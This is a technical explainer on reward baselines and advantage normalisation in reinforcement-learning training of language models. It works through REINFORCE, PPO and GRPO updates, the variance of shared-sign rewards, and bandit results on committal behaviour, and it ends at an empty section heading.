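# Advantage normalisation when all rewards share a sign: gradient direction, drift and lost scale information

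## How does a reward change a language model's behaviour?

Advantage normalisation is a step in training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves from evaluations of its own output, called rewards. Before updating the model's parameters, the training code takes the rewards for a set of responses, subtracts their mean and divides the result by their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean matters most when all the rewards have the same sign, because without it the update pushes the probability of every response in the same direction, whether the response was good or bad.

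A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats until the response $y$ is complete. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ are its parameters. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy.

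In each iteration of training, the policy generates responses to prompts from a dataset, each response receives a numerical reward, and an optimiser adjusts $\theta$ to make responses with high rewards more probable. The reward may come from a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences to score a response given its prompt. It may also come from an automatic checker, a program that tests whether a mathematical answer is right or whether a piece of code works. In *Lecture 3* of his course on post-training (the training that follows a language model's initial training on text), Lambert points out that the same algorithms work with either source of reward.

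### The REINFORCE update

The quantity to maximise is the average reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$. Nobody can sum over all possible responses, but the gradient of this sum has a form that sampling can estimate. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

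The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is called the score of the response. It points in the direction in parameter space that increases the probability of $y$ fastest. The term comes from statistics and does not refer to the quality of the response. Because the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, the score of a response is the sum of the scores of its tokens.

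The recipe that follows is to sample some responses, multiply the score of each by its reward, average, and take a step. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave it the name REINFORCE and the general form

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $b$ is a baseline, a number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward and that does not depend on the response under judgement. The letters of the name abbreviate the formula: the change in the parameters is a step size that is never negative, times the reward after subtraction of the baseline, times the "characteristic eligibility", which is Williams's expression for the score. He proved that, with one step size for all parameters, the average update equals that step size times the gradient of the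 expected reward. The algorithm gets there without building any model of how reward depends on output.

The advantage, $A$, is the number that multiplies the score. It is the reward after any subtraction and scaling. In REINFORCE it is $r - b$, or just the reward if there is no baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, expresses supervised fine-tuning in the same form, with responses from a dataset that people selected and a multiplier of 1 for every response. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the responses itself, and the advantage determines the sign and size of each response's weight.

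To see what the update does to probabilities, take a policy that chooses among a short list of answers. It holds one number $z_k$ per answer, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Then $\log \pi_a = z_a - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The derivative of this with respect to $z_a$ is $1 - \pi_a$, and with respect to any other logit $z_k$ it is $-\pi_k$. So after the policy samples answer $a$ with advantage $A$, a step of size $\eta$ changes the logits by

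$$\Delta z = \eta\, A\,(e_a - \pi),$$

where $e_a$ is the one-hot vector of $a$, with a 1 in the place of answer $a$ and 0 everywhere else. Williams works out the case of two answers, coded 0 and 1, where the bracket reduces to the sampled output minus the probability of a 1.

Suppose three answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the policy samples the second with advantage $A = 1$ and learning rate $\eta = 0.1$. The logits change by −0.05, +0.07 and −0.02, and the probabilities become about 0.479, 0.324 and 0.197. With $A = -1$, the logits change by the same amounts with opposite signs, and the second answer's probability falls to about 0.277. The logit changes always sum to zero. The sampled answer's logit changes in proportion to $1 - \pi_a$, where $\pi_a$ is that answer's probability, so sampling a rare answer once moves its logit further than sampling a common one.

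This rule depends on the answer's quality only through $A$. If $A$ is positive, the sampled answer becomes more likely, even when it is the worst on the list. This tendency to make whatever the policy just sampled more likely, regardless of quality, is called committal behaviour.

A real language model has a softmax over its vocabulary at every token position, rather than a separate logit for each whole response. The softmax rule gives the exact derivative with respect to the logits at each position. But the optimiser changes parameters that all positions and prompts share, so an update that changes one token's logit can also change others. The logits can therefore change differently from what the rule alone suggests.

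### What a constant does on average

Suppose every response earned the same reward. The update would still have something to multiply the score by, and each individual step would still move the policy. On average the steps cancel, and the proof takes two lines:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

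$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] - b \cdot 0.$$

Probabilities must sum to one, so no parameter change can raise them all, and the expected score is zero. Subtracting a baseline from the reward changes the expected gradient by the baseline times this zero, which leaves it unchanged. In the softmax example, answer $a$ is sampled with probability $\pi_a$, so the average of $e_a - \pi$ is $\pi - \pi = 0$. Rare answers get larger pushes than common ones but are sampled less often, so the pushes cancel exactly on average.

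The baseline may depend on the prompt and on earlier rewards, but not on the sampled response, because then it could not be taken outside the expectation. Williams said that his analysis offered no basis for choosing among the baselines that meet this condition. The case for subtracting one rested on simulations, in which a baseline that tracked recent rewards greatly sped up convergence and sometimes changed the outcome qualitatively. The usual explanation is that such a baseline reduces variance. The effects of a constant added to every reward cancel in expectation but generally not in a finite sample, and the larger the constant, the larger the error it leaves in the gradient estimate.

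Random drift is movement of the policy caused by which responses happened to be sampled, and it is zero on average. Systematic drift is movement that has a non-zero average and would occur even if every response earned the same reward. The identity above rules out systematic drift from a constant reward as long as training is on-policy, meaning that the sampler (the copy of the model that generates responses) and the trainer (the copy whose gradients the optimiser uses) assign the same probabilities. The identity fails when the two copies assign different probabilities.

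### Where rewards of one sign come from

Shared-sign rewards are all positive or all negative across the samples an update uses. They arise in ordinary practice for several unrelated reasons.

The simplest source of reward is an automatic checker. *DeepSeekMath* used reward models, but much of the later work gives the same algorithm rewards of 1 and 0. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, a response earns 1 if its answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Zero has no sign, but without a baseline a wrong answer produces no update, so no sampled response has its probability directly lowered. Wrong answers lose probability only when the policy samples a right one, because the softmax makes probabilities sum to 1 and raising one response's probability leaves less for the rest.

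Rewards can also all be zero or negative, as when a response loses a point for each formatting error and earns nothing for being clean. Training runs that use a reward model usually penalise the policy for departing from a frozen earlier copy of itself, the reference model. In the code in Lambert's *Lecture 4*, the only reward for every token except the last is this penalty, $-\beta\,(\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\beta$ sets its strength. The average of the bracketed term over the policy's own samples is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is never negative. These token rewards are therefore zero or negative on average, though individual ones can be positive.

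Reward models are the subtler case. Developers typically train them on comparisons: people see two responses to one prompt and pick the better. The loss for a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a predicted probability that people prefer $y^+$. Only the difference appears. Add 10 to every reward and the loss is the same, so a model that gives three responses 7.1, 7.4 and 6.9 fits the comparisons exactly as well as one that gives them −2.9, −2.6 and −3.1. The zero point is arbitrary, and with it the sign. The shift can even vary from prompt to prompt, since both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt.

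*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, notes that the reward model's loss is "invariant to shifts in reward". It therefore adds a bias that gives demonstrations by human labellers a mean reward of 0 before reinforcement learning starts. This sets the average across the whole dataset but not the zero point for each prompt, so the rewards can still all be negative when all of the policy's responses score below the demonstrations. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports that reward values varied substantially during the reward model's training, and it addresses this with an extra loss term resembling L2 regularisation, a penalty on squared magnitudes. A loss that depends only on differences between rewards does not constrain their overall level, which may partly explain the volatility.

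### Centring, scaling, PPO and GRPO

Once rewards are assigned, training code can remove the effect of an arbitrary zero point by comparing responses with one another. A group is the set of responses that the policy samples for one prompt in one update. A batch is all the responses, over all prompts, that the update uses. Centring subtracts the mean reward from each reward, so the advantages average zero over the samples used to compute that mean. Scaling divides the centred rewards by their standard deviation. Advantage normalisation is centring followed by scaling, and the code can do each step over either a group or the batch.

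Two algorithms supply the setting for nearly everything that follows. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), adds three things to REINFORCE. The first is a learned value function, in language-model training usually a network about as large as the policy, which predicts at every token the reward still to come. PPO uses the prediction as its baseline, so different tokens of one response can have different advantages. The second is the importance ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$, the probability of a sampled token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The ratio corrects for the fact that, after one gradient step on a batch, the responses no longer come from the current policy. The third is clipping. PPO maximises

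$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

with $\varepsilon$ typically between 0.1 and 0.2. At the first step $\rho = 1$ and the gradient is the advantage times the score, exactly as in REINFORCE. Later, if $A$ is positive, the gradient vanishes once $\rho$ exceeds $1 + \varepsilon$; if $A$ is negative, it vanishes once $\rho$ drops below $1 - \varepsilon$. Clipping thus limits how far one batch can move the policy, but the direction still comes from the sign of $A$. In Lambert's PPO code the advantages are also centred and scaled over the batch, on the ground that batches with uniformly high or low rewards could otherwise produce outsized gradients.

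Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, keeps the ratio and the clipping and drops the value function. The paper's reasons are the memory and computation that a second large network costs, and the difficulty of training accurate predictions for every token when the reward model usually assesses only the last. In its place GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the prompt, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives every token of response $i$ the advantage

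$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Adding a constant to all the rewards in the group, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves $A_i$ unchanged. *DeepSeekMath* says that this suits reward models, which are trained on comparisons between responses to the same question. GRPO also penalises distance from the reference model, but as a separate term in the loss, so the penalty does not affect the mean or standard deviation of the rewards.

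Suppose two of eight responses in a group are right, and rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO therefore pushes the two right answers up and the six wrong ones down, whereas raw rewards would have left the wrong ones alone. The group mean includes the reward of the response being scored, so it is not quite a baseline in Williams's sense. With centring alone, this only multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$.

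If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every centred reward is zero. Such a group, called a silent group, contributes nothing to the policy-gradient part of the update. Its standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation ($10^{-4}$ in Lambert's code) to avoid dividing zero by zero and keep the result at zero.

In the original GRPO experiment, the policy generated 64 responses per question and was updated once after each round of generation. With one update per round, the ratio stays at 1, so clipping has no effect. The method is then REINFORCE with a normalised advantage, a penalty for distance and a division by response length.

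## What does one update do when every reward is positive?

Suppose the three answers from the softmax example, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, receive rewards of 10, 11 and 12. The most likely answer now has the lowest reward, and the least likely has the highest. A reward model could easily produce all-positive rewards like these, since its zero point is arbitrary.

Suppose the policy samples the worst answer. Without a baseline, that answer's advantage is 10, and the rule $\Delta z = \eta A\,(e_a - \pi)$ changes the logits by η × 10 × (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) = η × (5, −3, −2). The worst answer's logit rises, and the logits of both better answers fall. With a step size of η = 0.1, the worst answer's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.68.

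The mean reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 11 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.7. Subtracting it gives the same sample an advantage of −0.7, which changes the logits by (−0.35, 0.21, 0.14) times the step size and lowers the worst answer's probability to 0.487. The table gives the logit changes for every answer the policy might sample, in units of the step size.

| Sampled answer | Chance | No baseline | Baseline of 10.7 |
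|---|---|---|---|
| Worst (reward 10) | 0.5 | (5, −3, −2) | (−0.35, 0.21, 0.14) |
| Middle (reward 11) | 0.3 | (−5.5, 7.7, −2.2) | (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06) |
| Best (reward 12) | 0.2 | (−6, −3.6, 9.6) | (−0.65, −0.39, 1.04) |
| Average | | (−0.35, 0.09, 0.26) | (−0.35, 0.09, 0.26) |

### Each sample and the average

Both rules have the same average update, which correctly lowers the worst answer's logit and raises the best answer's logit the most. In general, the average change in the logit of answer $k$ is $\eta\,\pi_k\,(r_k - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the policy's mean reward. The mean therefore appears in the average update whether or not the training code subtracts it.

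Without a baseline, the worst answer's logit rises by 5 when the policy samples that answer, which happens half of the time. The other half of the time, the policy samples a different answer and the logit falls by 5.5 or 6. These falls are larger than the rise because the other answers have higher rewards, so the logit falls by 0.35 on average.

When every reward is positive, each sampled response pushes its own probability up, regardless of its quality. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) describes this as committal behaviour. Averaged over the policy's own samples, however, the update makes answers with below-average rewards less likely, because an answer's probability also changes when the policy samples something else. With enough samples per update, training without a baseline would take practically the same step as training with one.

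### How many samples is enough?

The variance of the update measures how far single samples scatter around the average. For a vector it is the sum of the variances of the components, which equals the average squared length of the update minus the squared length of the average update. The squared lengths of $e_a - \pi$ for the three answers are 0.38, 0.78 and 0.98, so at a step size of 1 and without a baseline,

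$$0.5 \cdot 10^2 \cdot 0.38 + 0.3 \cdot 11^2 \cdot 0.78 + 0.2 \cdot 12^2 \cdot 0.98 - 0.198 \approx 75.3.$$

Replacing the rewards with the advantages −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3 reduces the same sum to about 0.25, so subtracting one number cuts the variance by a factor of roughly 300.

Averaging over $N$ independent samples divides the variance by $N$. The signal, meaning the length of the average update, is $\sqrt{0.198} \approx 0.45$. Without a baseline, the standard error equals the signal at $N = 75.3/0.198 \approx 380$ samples. With the baseline, this takes only 1 or 2 samples. In a group of eight responses, the standard error is about 3.1 without a baseline, seven times the signal, and 0.18 with the baseline.

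Nearly all of this noise comes from the level of the rewards. Without a baseline, about 4 samples would be enough for rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but rewards of 100, 101 and 102 would need about 32,000. The problem is therefore mild for an automatic checker that gives 1 or 0, but can be severe for a reward model with an arbitrary zero point. Lambert counts larger batches among the easiest ways to stabilise this kind of training, but removing an offset by averaging takes far more samples than subtracting it.

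Noise that averages to zero still slows learning, because it limits the step size. Chung and colleagues quote the standard bound from optimisation theory. For a step of size $\alpha$ along a noisy gradient estimate $\hat g$ with mean $g$, the expected improvement in average reward is at least

$$\Big(\alpha - \frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\Big)\lVert g\rVert^2 - \frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat g),$$

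where $L$ limits how fast the true gradient can change from place to place. The bound guarantees progress only if $\alpha$ is below $2\lVert g\rVert^2 / \big(L\,(\lVert g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat g))\big)$. In the three-answer example, that ceiling is about 170 times lower without the baseline.

### Good answers that the batch misses

For a batch of responses to one prompt, the update without a baseline has a simple form. Let $f_k$ be the fraction of the batch that consists of answer $k$, and $\bar r_B$ the mean reward in the batch. Then

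$$\Delta z_k = \eta\,\big(f_k\, r_k - \pi_k\, \bar r_B\big).$$

If every reward is close to some constant $c$, the change in answer $k$'s logit is roughly $\eta\,c\,(f_k - \pi_k)$, so the policy moves towards whatever frequencies the batch happened to contain. An answer missing from the batch has $f_k = 0$, so its logit falls by $\eta\,\pi_k\,\bar r_B$ however good it is.

A batch of four responses omits the best of the three answers 41% of the time ($0.8^4$). If the batch contains the worst answer three times and the middle one once, the mean reward is 10.25 and the logits change by (2.38, −0.33, −2.05). The worst answer's logit rises, and the best answer's falls furthest. The middle answer's logit also falls, although the policy sampled it, because its share of the batch (a quarter) is smaller than its probability (0.3).

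Subtracting the batch's own mean, 10.25, makes the logit changes (−0.19, 0.19, 0). The advantages then sum to zero, so the term that pushed down the missing answer vanishes. Subtracting the policy's true mean, 10.7, would raise the missing best answer's logit by 0.09, since this batch was worse than average. Neither kind of centring fully protects missing answers, because an answer whose logit doesn't change can still lose probability when the update raises a common answer.

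*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a single update of a softmax over tokens, some correct and some incorrect. It splits the change in the total probability of correct tokens into three parts. Sampled correct tokens and sampled incorrect tokens each contribute zero or more, while the contribution from unsampled tokens can have either sign. When the probability-weighted sum of the sampled rewards is positive, every unsampled logit falls, including those of correct tokens. The magnitudes do not carry over to REINFORCE, because the *BroRL* update weights each sampled token's contribution by its probability and REINFORCE does not, but unsampled logits still fall under REINFORCE if all the sampled rewards are positive.

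The expected size of a token's contribution to the unsampled part depends on $p^2(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the token's probability and $N$ is the number of samples, and shrinks as $N$ grows. Liu and colleagues simulated 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct, with between 4 and 51,200 samples per step. Some correct tokens lost probability when there were few samples per step, but none did when there were very many. They centred the rewards over the batch, so centring alone did not prevent the losses.

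Correct answers can gain as a whole while those that the policy failed to sample lose, as Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues show in *F-GRPO* (2026). They also calculate how often a group sets this up. If the policy answers correctly with probability $\mu$, and a rare kind of correct answer has probability $\tau$, then a group of $N$ contains both right and wrong answers but misses the rare kind with probability

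$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N.$$

For $\mu = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.05$, this probability is 0.45 for a group of 2, 0.71 for 4, 0.66 for 8 and 0.19 for 32. Very small groups often leave the policy unchanged, and large groups usually contain the rare answer, so the risk is highest in between. In this example it peaks close to the group sizes of 8 and 16 used in many experiments. Where it peaks for a real model depends on how the model spreads its probability over correct answers.

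### When every reward is negative

Subtracting 22 from each reward makes them −12 for the worst answer, −11 for the middle one and −10 for the best, and leaves the differences between them unchanged. When the policy samples the best answer, the logits now change by −10 × (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) = (5, 3, −8), so the best answer's logit falls and the worst answer's rises most. Sampling the worst answer changes the logits by (−6, 3.6, 2.4), which happens to be the right direction.

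When every reward is negative, the update lowers the logit of each sampled answer and raises the logit of every answer missing from the batch, including bad ones. The average update is again (−0.35, 0.09, 0.26), and the variance, about 75.1, is almost the same as in the positive case. Subtracting the mean reward, now −11.3, gives exactly the same advantages as before, −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3. A later section covers what a model learns over a whole run of penalties.

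### The baseline with the least variance

The mean reward removes nearly all the excess variance, but another baseline removes slightly more. Write $S$ for the score. Since the average update does not depend on the baseline $b$, the variance is a quadratic function of it:

$$\mathrm{Var}(b) = b^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert S\rVert^2 - 2b\,\mathbb{E}\big[r\lVert S\rVert^2\big] + \mathrm{Var}(0).$$

In the example this is $0.62\,b^2 - 13.65\,b + 75.34$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

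$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\lVert S\rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\lVert S\rVert^2},$$

an average of the rewards in which each response counts in proportion to its squared score length. Here it comes to 11.01, with a variance of 0.19 against 0.25 for the mean. The best answer is rare, so its score is long, and this pulls $b^*$ above the ordinary mean.

Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, derived this baseline for agents that see only part of their environment's state. They also showed that using any other constant $b$ increases the variance by $\mathbb{E}\lVert S\rVert^2\,(b-b^*)^2$. This excess is 0.06 when the baseline is the mean, 10.7, and 75.2 when there is no baseline. Adding a constant to every reward moves the mean and $b^*$ by the same amount, so the excess with the mean stays at 0.06, while the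 excess with no baseline grows with the square of the offset.

The mean can do much worse than this. With only two answers, Greensmith and colleagues recover Dayan's 1990 result that the best baseline, $b^*$, weights each reward by the probability of the *other* answer. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the rewards are 10 and 12, $b^*$ is 11.8. The logits then change by (−0.18, 0.18) whichever answer the policy samples, so the update has no variance. With the mean reward of 10.2 as the baseline, nine samples in ten change the logits by (−0.02, 0.02) and the tenth changes them by (−1.62, 1.62). Greensmith and colleagues conclude that the mean is a good choice if reward and squared score length are nearly independent, which they are not here.

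Training code still usually subtracts the mean, mainly because computing $b^*$ requires the length of each response's own gradient. For a language model, each gradient has billions of components, and ordinary training code computes only the sum of the gradients over the batch. *DORA* (2026), which describes a training system for language models, writes $b^*$ as the mean reward plus a correction for the relationship between reward and gradient size, and calls the correction generally impractical to compute.

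In *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025) replace the gradient lengths with token counts, which are easier to measure. If the gradients of different tokens are roughly orthogonal and similar in size, the squared length of a response's score is proportional to its number of tokens, and $b^*$ becomes a length-weighted mean reward. They compared this method with GRPO on mathematics problems, using eight responses per question and strictly on-policy updates. Their method reached 68.5% accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school competition, against 68.0% for GRPO, and 50.0% on AIME 2025 against 50.2%. These gaps are small, and because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the baseline.

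The computational objection is weaker than it used to be. Because the update is linear in the baseline, *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) accumulates two sums in a single backward pass, one of scores multiplied by rewards and one of scores alone, then combines them after computing $b$ from the gradient lengths. It reports that this adds little time or memory. However, the method gives one baseline for the whole batch rather than one for each prompt.

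It is also unclear whether minimising variance is the right goal. The variance is quadratic in the baseline, so two baselines equally far above and below $b^*$ give the same variance. In the three-answer example, baselines of 9.51 and 12.51 both give a variance of about 1.6, but an update with 9.51 raises the probability of whichever answer the policy samples, while an update with 12.51 lowers it. Chung and colleagues used such pairs to show that baselines with identical variance can lead training to different policies, as the next section describes. They also found that the mean reward tends to lie above $b^*$ once the policy favours good answers. For instance, if the probabilities of the worst and best answers are swapped, the mean becomes 11.3 and $b^*$ becomes 10.99, which makes the mean the less committal baseline.

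## Can a policy settle on a bad answer because it was sampled first?

The noise that a shared sign adds to an update averages out over many samples from the same policy. During training, however, the policy changes after every update, and the updated policy generates the next responses. An answer that gains probability from one update is sampled more often for the next, which raises its probability again.

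With no baseline, a step size of 0.1 and one response per update, a policy choosing among the three answers with rewards of 10, 11 and 12 can move towards the worst one, which starts at a probability of 0.5. If the policy samples that answer four times in a row, its probability rises to 0.68, 0.78, 0.83 and then 0.86, while the best answer's falls from 0.2 to 0.06. The chance of such a streak is 22%, compared with 6% if the policy did not change between samples. The average update at each of these policies still points in the right direction, but a training run follows only one path, and unlucky early samples change what the policy samples later.

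### Random drift over many updates

Suppose two answers are equally likely and both earn 10. With a step size of 0.01 and no baseline, each update moves the log-odds between them (the difference between their logits) by 0.1, up or down with equal chance. The moves average zero, but as in a random walk, the typical displacement grows with the square root of the number of updates. After 100 updates it is about 1, which corresponds to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Subtracting the mean reward would make every advantage zero, so the policy would not move.

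If one answer earns 11 and the other 10, the average update from even odds moves the log-odds towards the better answer by 0.005 at a step size of $\eta = 0.01$. This progress grows in proportion to the number of updates and matches the drift after about 440 updates, whatever the step size, provided that the odds are still roughly even. By then the drift in log-odds is about $220\,\eta$. At $\eta = 0.001$ that is 0.22, and the policy remains close to even. At $\eta = 0.1$ it is 22, so the policy will have gone most of the way to one answer or the other long before the difference in reward could outweigh the drift. With a baseline of 10.5, every update would move the log-odds by $0.5\,\eta$ towards the better answer, whichever answer the policy sampled.

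The policy's behaviour near the extremes depends on the update rule. The ordinary gradient includes the factor $1 - \pi_a$, which makes its steps shrink as the policy becomes more deterministic. The strongest results on early commitment concern a different rule, whose steps don't shrink in this way.

### The natural policy gradient

The natural policy gradient multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, $F = \mathbb{E}[S S^\top]$, where $S$ is the score. This matrix measures how much a small parameter change in each direction alters the policy's probabilities. Dividing by it therefore makes steps comparable in terms of the distribution rather than the parameters. For a softmax over a list of answers, sampling answer $a$ produces the update

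$$z_a \leftarrow z_a + \alpha\,\frac{r_a - b}{\pi_a},$$

and the other logits stay where they are. An answer with probability 0.999 still gets a full step of about $\alpha(r_a - b)$, where the ordinary gradient would give it a thousandth of that. The attraction of the method is speed. With exact gradients it approaches the best policy exponentially fast.

Chung and colleagues showed how a policy can settle on a bad option when its gradients are sampled. They used bandits, problems in which a policy repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options, called arms, and receives a reward each time. In their simplest bandit, the better arm gives a reward of 1, the worse arm gives 0 and the baseline is −1. The advantages are therefore 2 and 1, as if those were the rewards and there were no baseline. A single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of the better arm, $p = \sigma(\theta)$. With step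 size $\alpha$, choosing the better arm raises $\theta$ by $2\alpha/p$, and choosing the worse arm lowers it by $\alpha/(1-p)$. The average change is $+\alpha$ at every $p$, so the expected update always raises the probability of the better arm.

Chung and colleagues ran this 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The worse arm won in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

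They also proved that for any fixed negative baseline and any fixed step size, the policy has a positive chance of choosing the worse arm forever. Each choice of the worse arm lowers $\theta$ by at least $\alpha\lvert b\rvert$. After $t$ such choices in a row, the probability $p_t$ of choosing the better arm is below $e^{\theta_0 - \alpha\lvert b\rvert t}$, where $\theta_0$ is the starting value. This bound shrinks geometrically, so the $p_t$ have a finite sum, and the chance of never choosing the better arm, $\prod_t (1 - p_t)$, is therefore above zero. With a baseline of −1, a step size of 0.5 and even odds at the start, successive choices of the worse arm raise its probability from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.84, 0.91 and 0.94. The product of the whole sequence is about 0.24, so nearly a quarter of such runs would never try the better arm. Starting with a preference for the better arm lowers the risk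 but does not remove it, because a short run of worse-arm choices can bring $\theta$ below zero.

Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 solves the problem in this bandit. The worse arm's advantage is then negative, so choosing it also moves the policy towards the better arm.

### Equal variance, different outcomes

A baseline of −1 gives noisier updates than one between 0 and 1, so this comparison doesn't show whether variance is the cause. To test this, Chung and colleagues compared baselines with equal variance, set equally far above and below the minimum-variance baseline $b^*$. For the two-armed bandit, where $b^* = 1 - p$, they proved that a baseline more than 1 below $b^*$ can leave the policy stuck on the worse arm, while any baseline within 1 of $b^*$ leads to the better arm. With a baseline 1 or more above $b^*$, $\theta$ eventually exceeds any given threshold, though it may fall back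 below it.

Their three-armed bandit has rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy starts with a probability of 0.6% on the best arm, 12% on the second and 88% on the worst. With the baseline set 0.5 below the minimum-variance baseline $b^*$, some of 15 runs settled on the second arm. With the baseline set 0.5 above $b^*$, all 15 reached the best arm. Some runs also failed with $b^*$ itself. With the policy's mean reward as the baseline, which has more variance, every run succeeded, but slowly. A repeat with 40 runs showed the same pattern. From a uniform start, the differences were smaller and $b^*$ did very well, although the lower baseline still failed in some runs.

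They then proved that the minimum-variance baseline can fail even without a bad start. In a uniform policy $b^*$ is about 0.57, below the second arm's reward of 0.7, so choosing the second arm makes it more likely. As the policy comes to favour that arm, $b^*$ falls towards 0.5. This happens because the baseline weights rewards by squared score length, and the score of a near-certain choice is almost zero, so the favoured arm's reward contributes almost nothing to the average. The second arm's advantage therefore never disappears, and the policy can go on choosing it forever.

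A baseline held between 0.7 and 1 cannot produce this trap, because only the best arm has a positive advantage. Chung and colleagues call this a gap baseline and prove that it leads to the best arm with probability one, despite its larger variance. In practice, setting it requires already knowing the two highest rewards. The comparison still shows that two baselines with equal variance can lead to different outcomes, and that the baseline with the least variance can fail where a noisier one succeeds. The outcome also depends on the sign of each answer's advantage.

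Chung and colleagues attribute the problem to the policy sampling its own training data. If a separate policy samples every arm with enough probability, and the update corrects for the difference between the two policies, the natural gradient converges to the best arm with any bounded baseline.

### The committal rate

In the three-armed bandit, the mean reward also starts at 0.57, but unlike $b^*$ it rises towards 0.7 as the policy concentrates on the second arm. That arm's advantage then shrinks towards zero, so further samples hardly move the policy.

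*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), which Mei wrote with Chung, Thomas and others, makes this precise with the committal rate, a measure from an earlier paper by Mei and colleagues. Imagine that the policy samples the same answer $a$ at every update. The committal rate is the largest power $\kappa$ for which the remaining probability, $1 - \pi_t(a)$, shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-\kappa}$. Formally,

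$$\kappa = \sup\Big\{\beta \ge 0 : \limsup_{t\to\infty}\; t^{\beta}\,\big[1 - \pi_t(a)\big] < \infty\Big\}.$$

Whether the policy can get stuck on an answer depends on how fast the probability of sampling any other answer shrinks, and the critical rate is $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of updates. At that rate, the sum of the probability over all updates is infinite, and the policy is certain to sample another answer eventually. If the probability shrinks like $1/t^{1+\epsilon}$ for some positive $\epsilon$, the sum is finite and the policy may never sample another answer.

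With positive rewards and no baseline, each natural gradient update adds at least a fixed amount to the sampled answer's logit, so the probability of the other answers falls exponentially and $\kappa$ is infinite. With the policy's mean reward as the baseline, $\kappa$ is exactly 1. For rewards between 0 and 1, the advantage of the favoured answer is then at most $1 - \pi(a)$, so its logit grows only logarithmically.

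*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* proves that with this baseline, and a step size that shrinks appropriately when rewards are noisy, the policy converges to the best answer with probability one. The expected shortfall in reward decreases at least as fast as $1/t$. When rewards are noiseless, a fixed step size is enough, and no update lowers the policy's expected reward. The variance of the natural-gradient update is unbounded with or without the baseline, so the baseline cannot produce convergence by bounding the variance.

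The constant can be very large. In a simulation with 20 arms and very noisy rewards, the best arm had a mean reward of about 0.97 and the second-best about 0.95. The policy started with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best arm and took about 8 million updates to leave it. The theorem also assumes that the baseline is the policy's true mean reward. Training code can only estimate this mean from samples, and the paper leaves the effect of estimation open.

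### The ordinary gradient without a baseline

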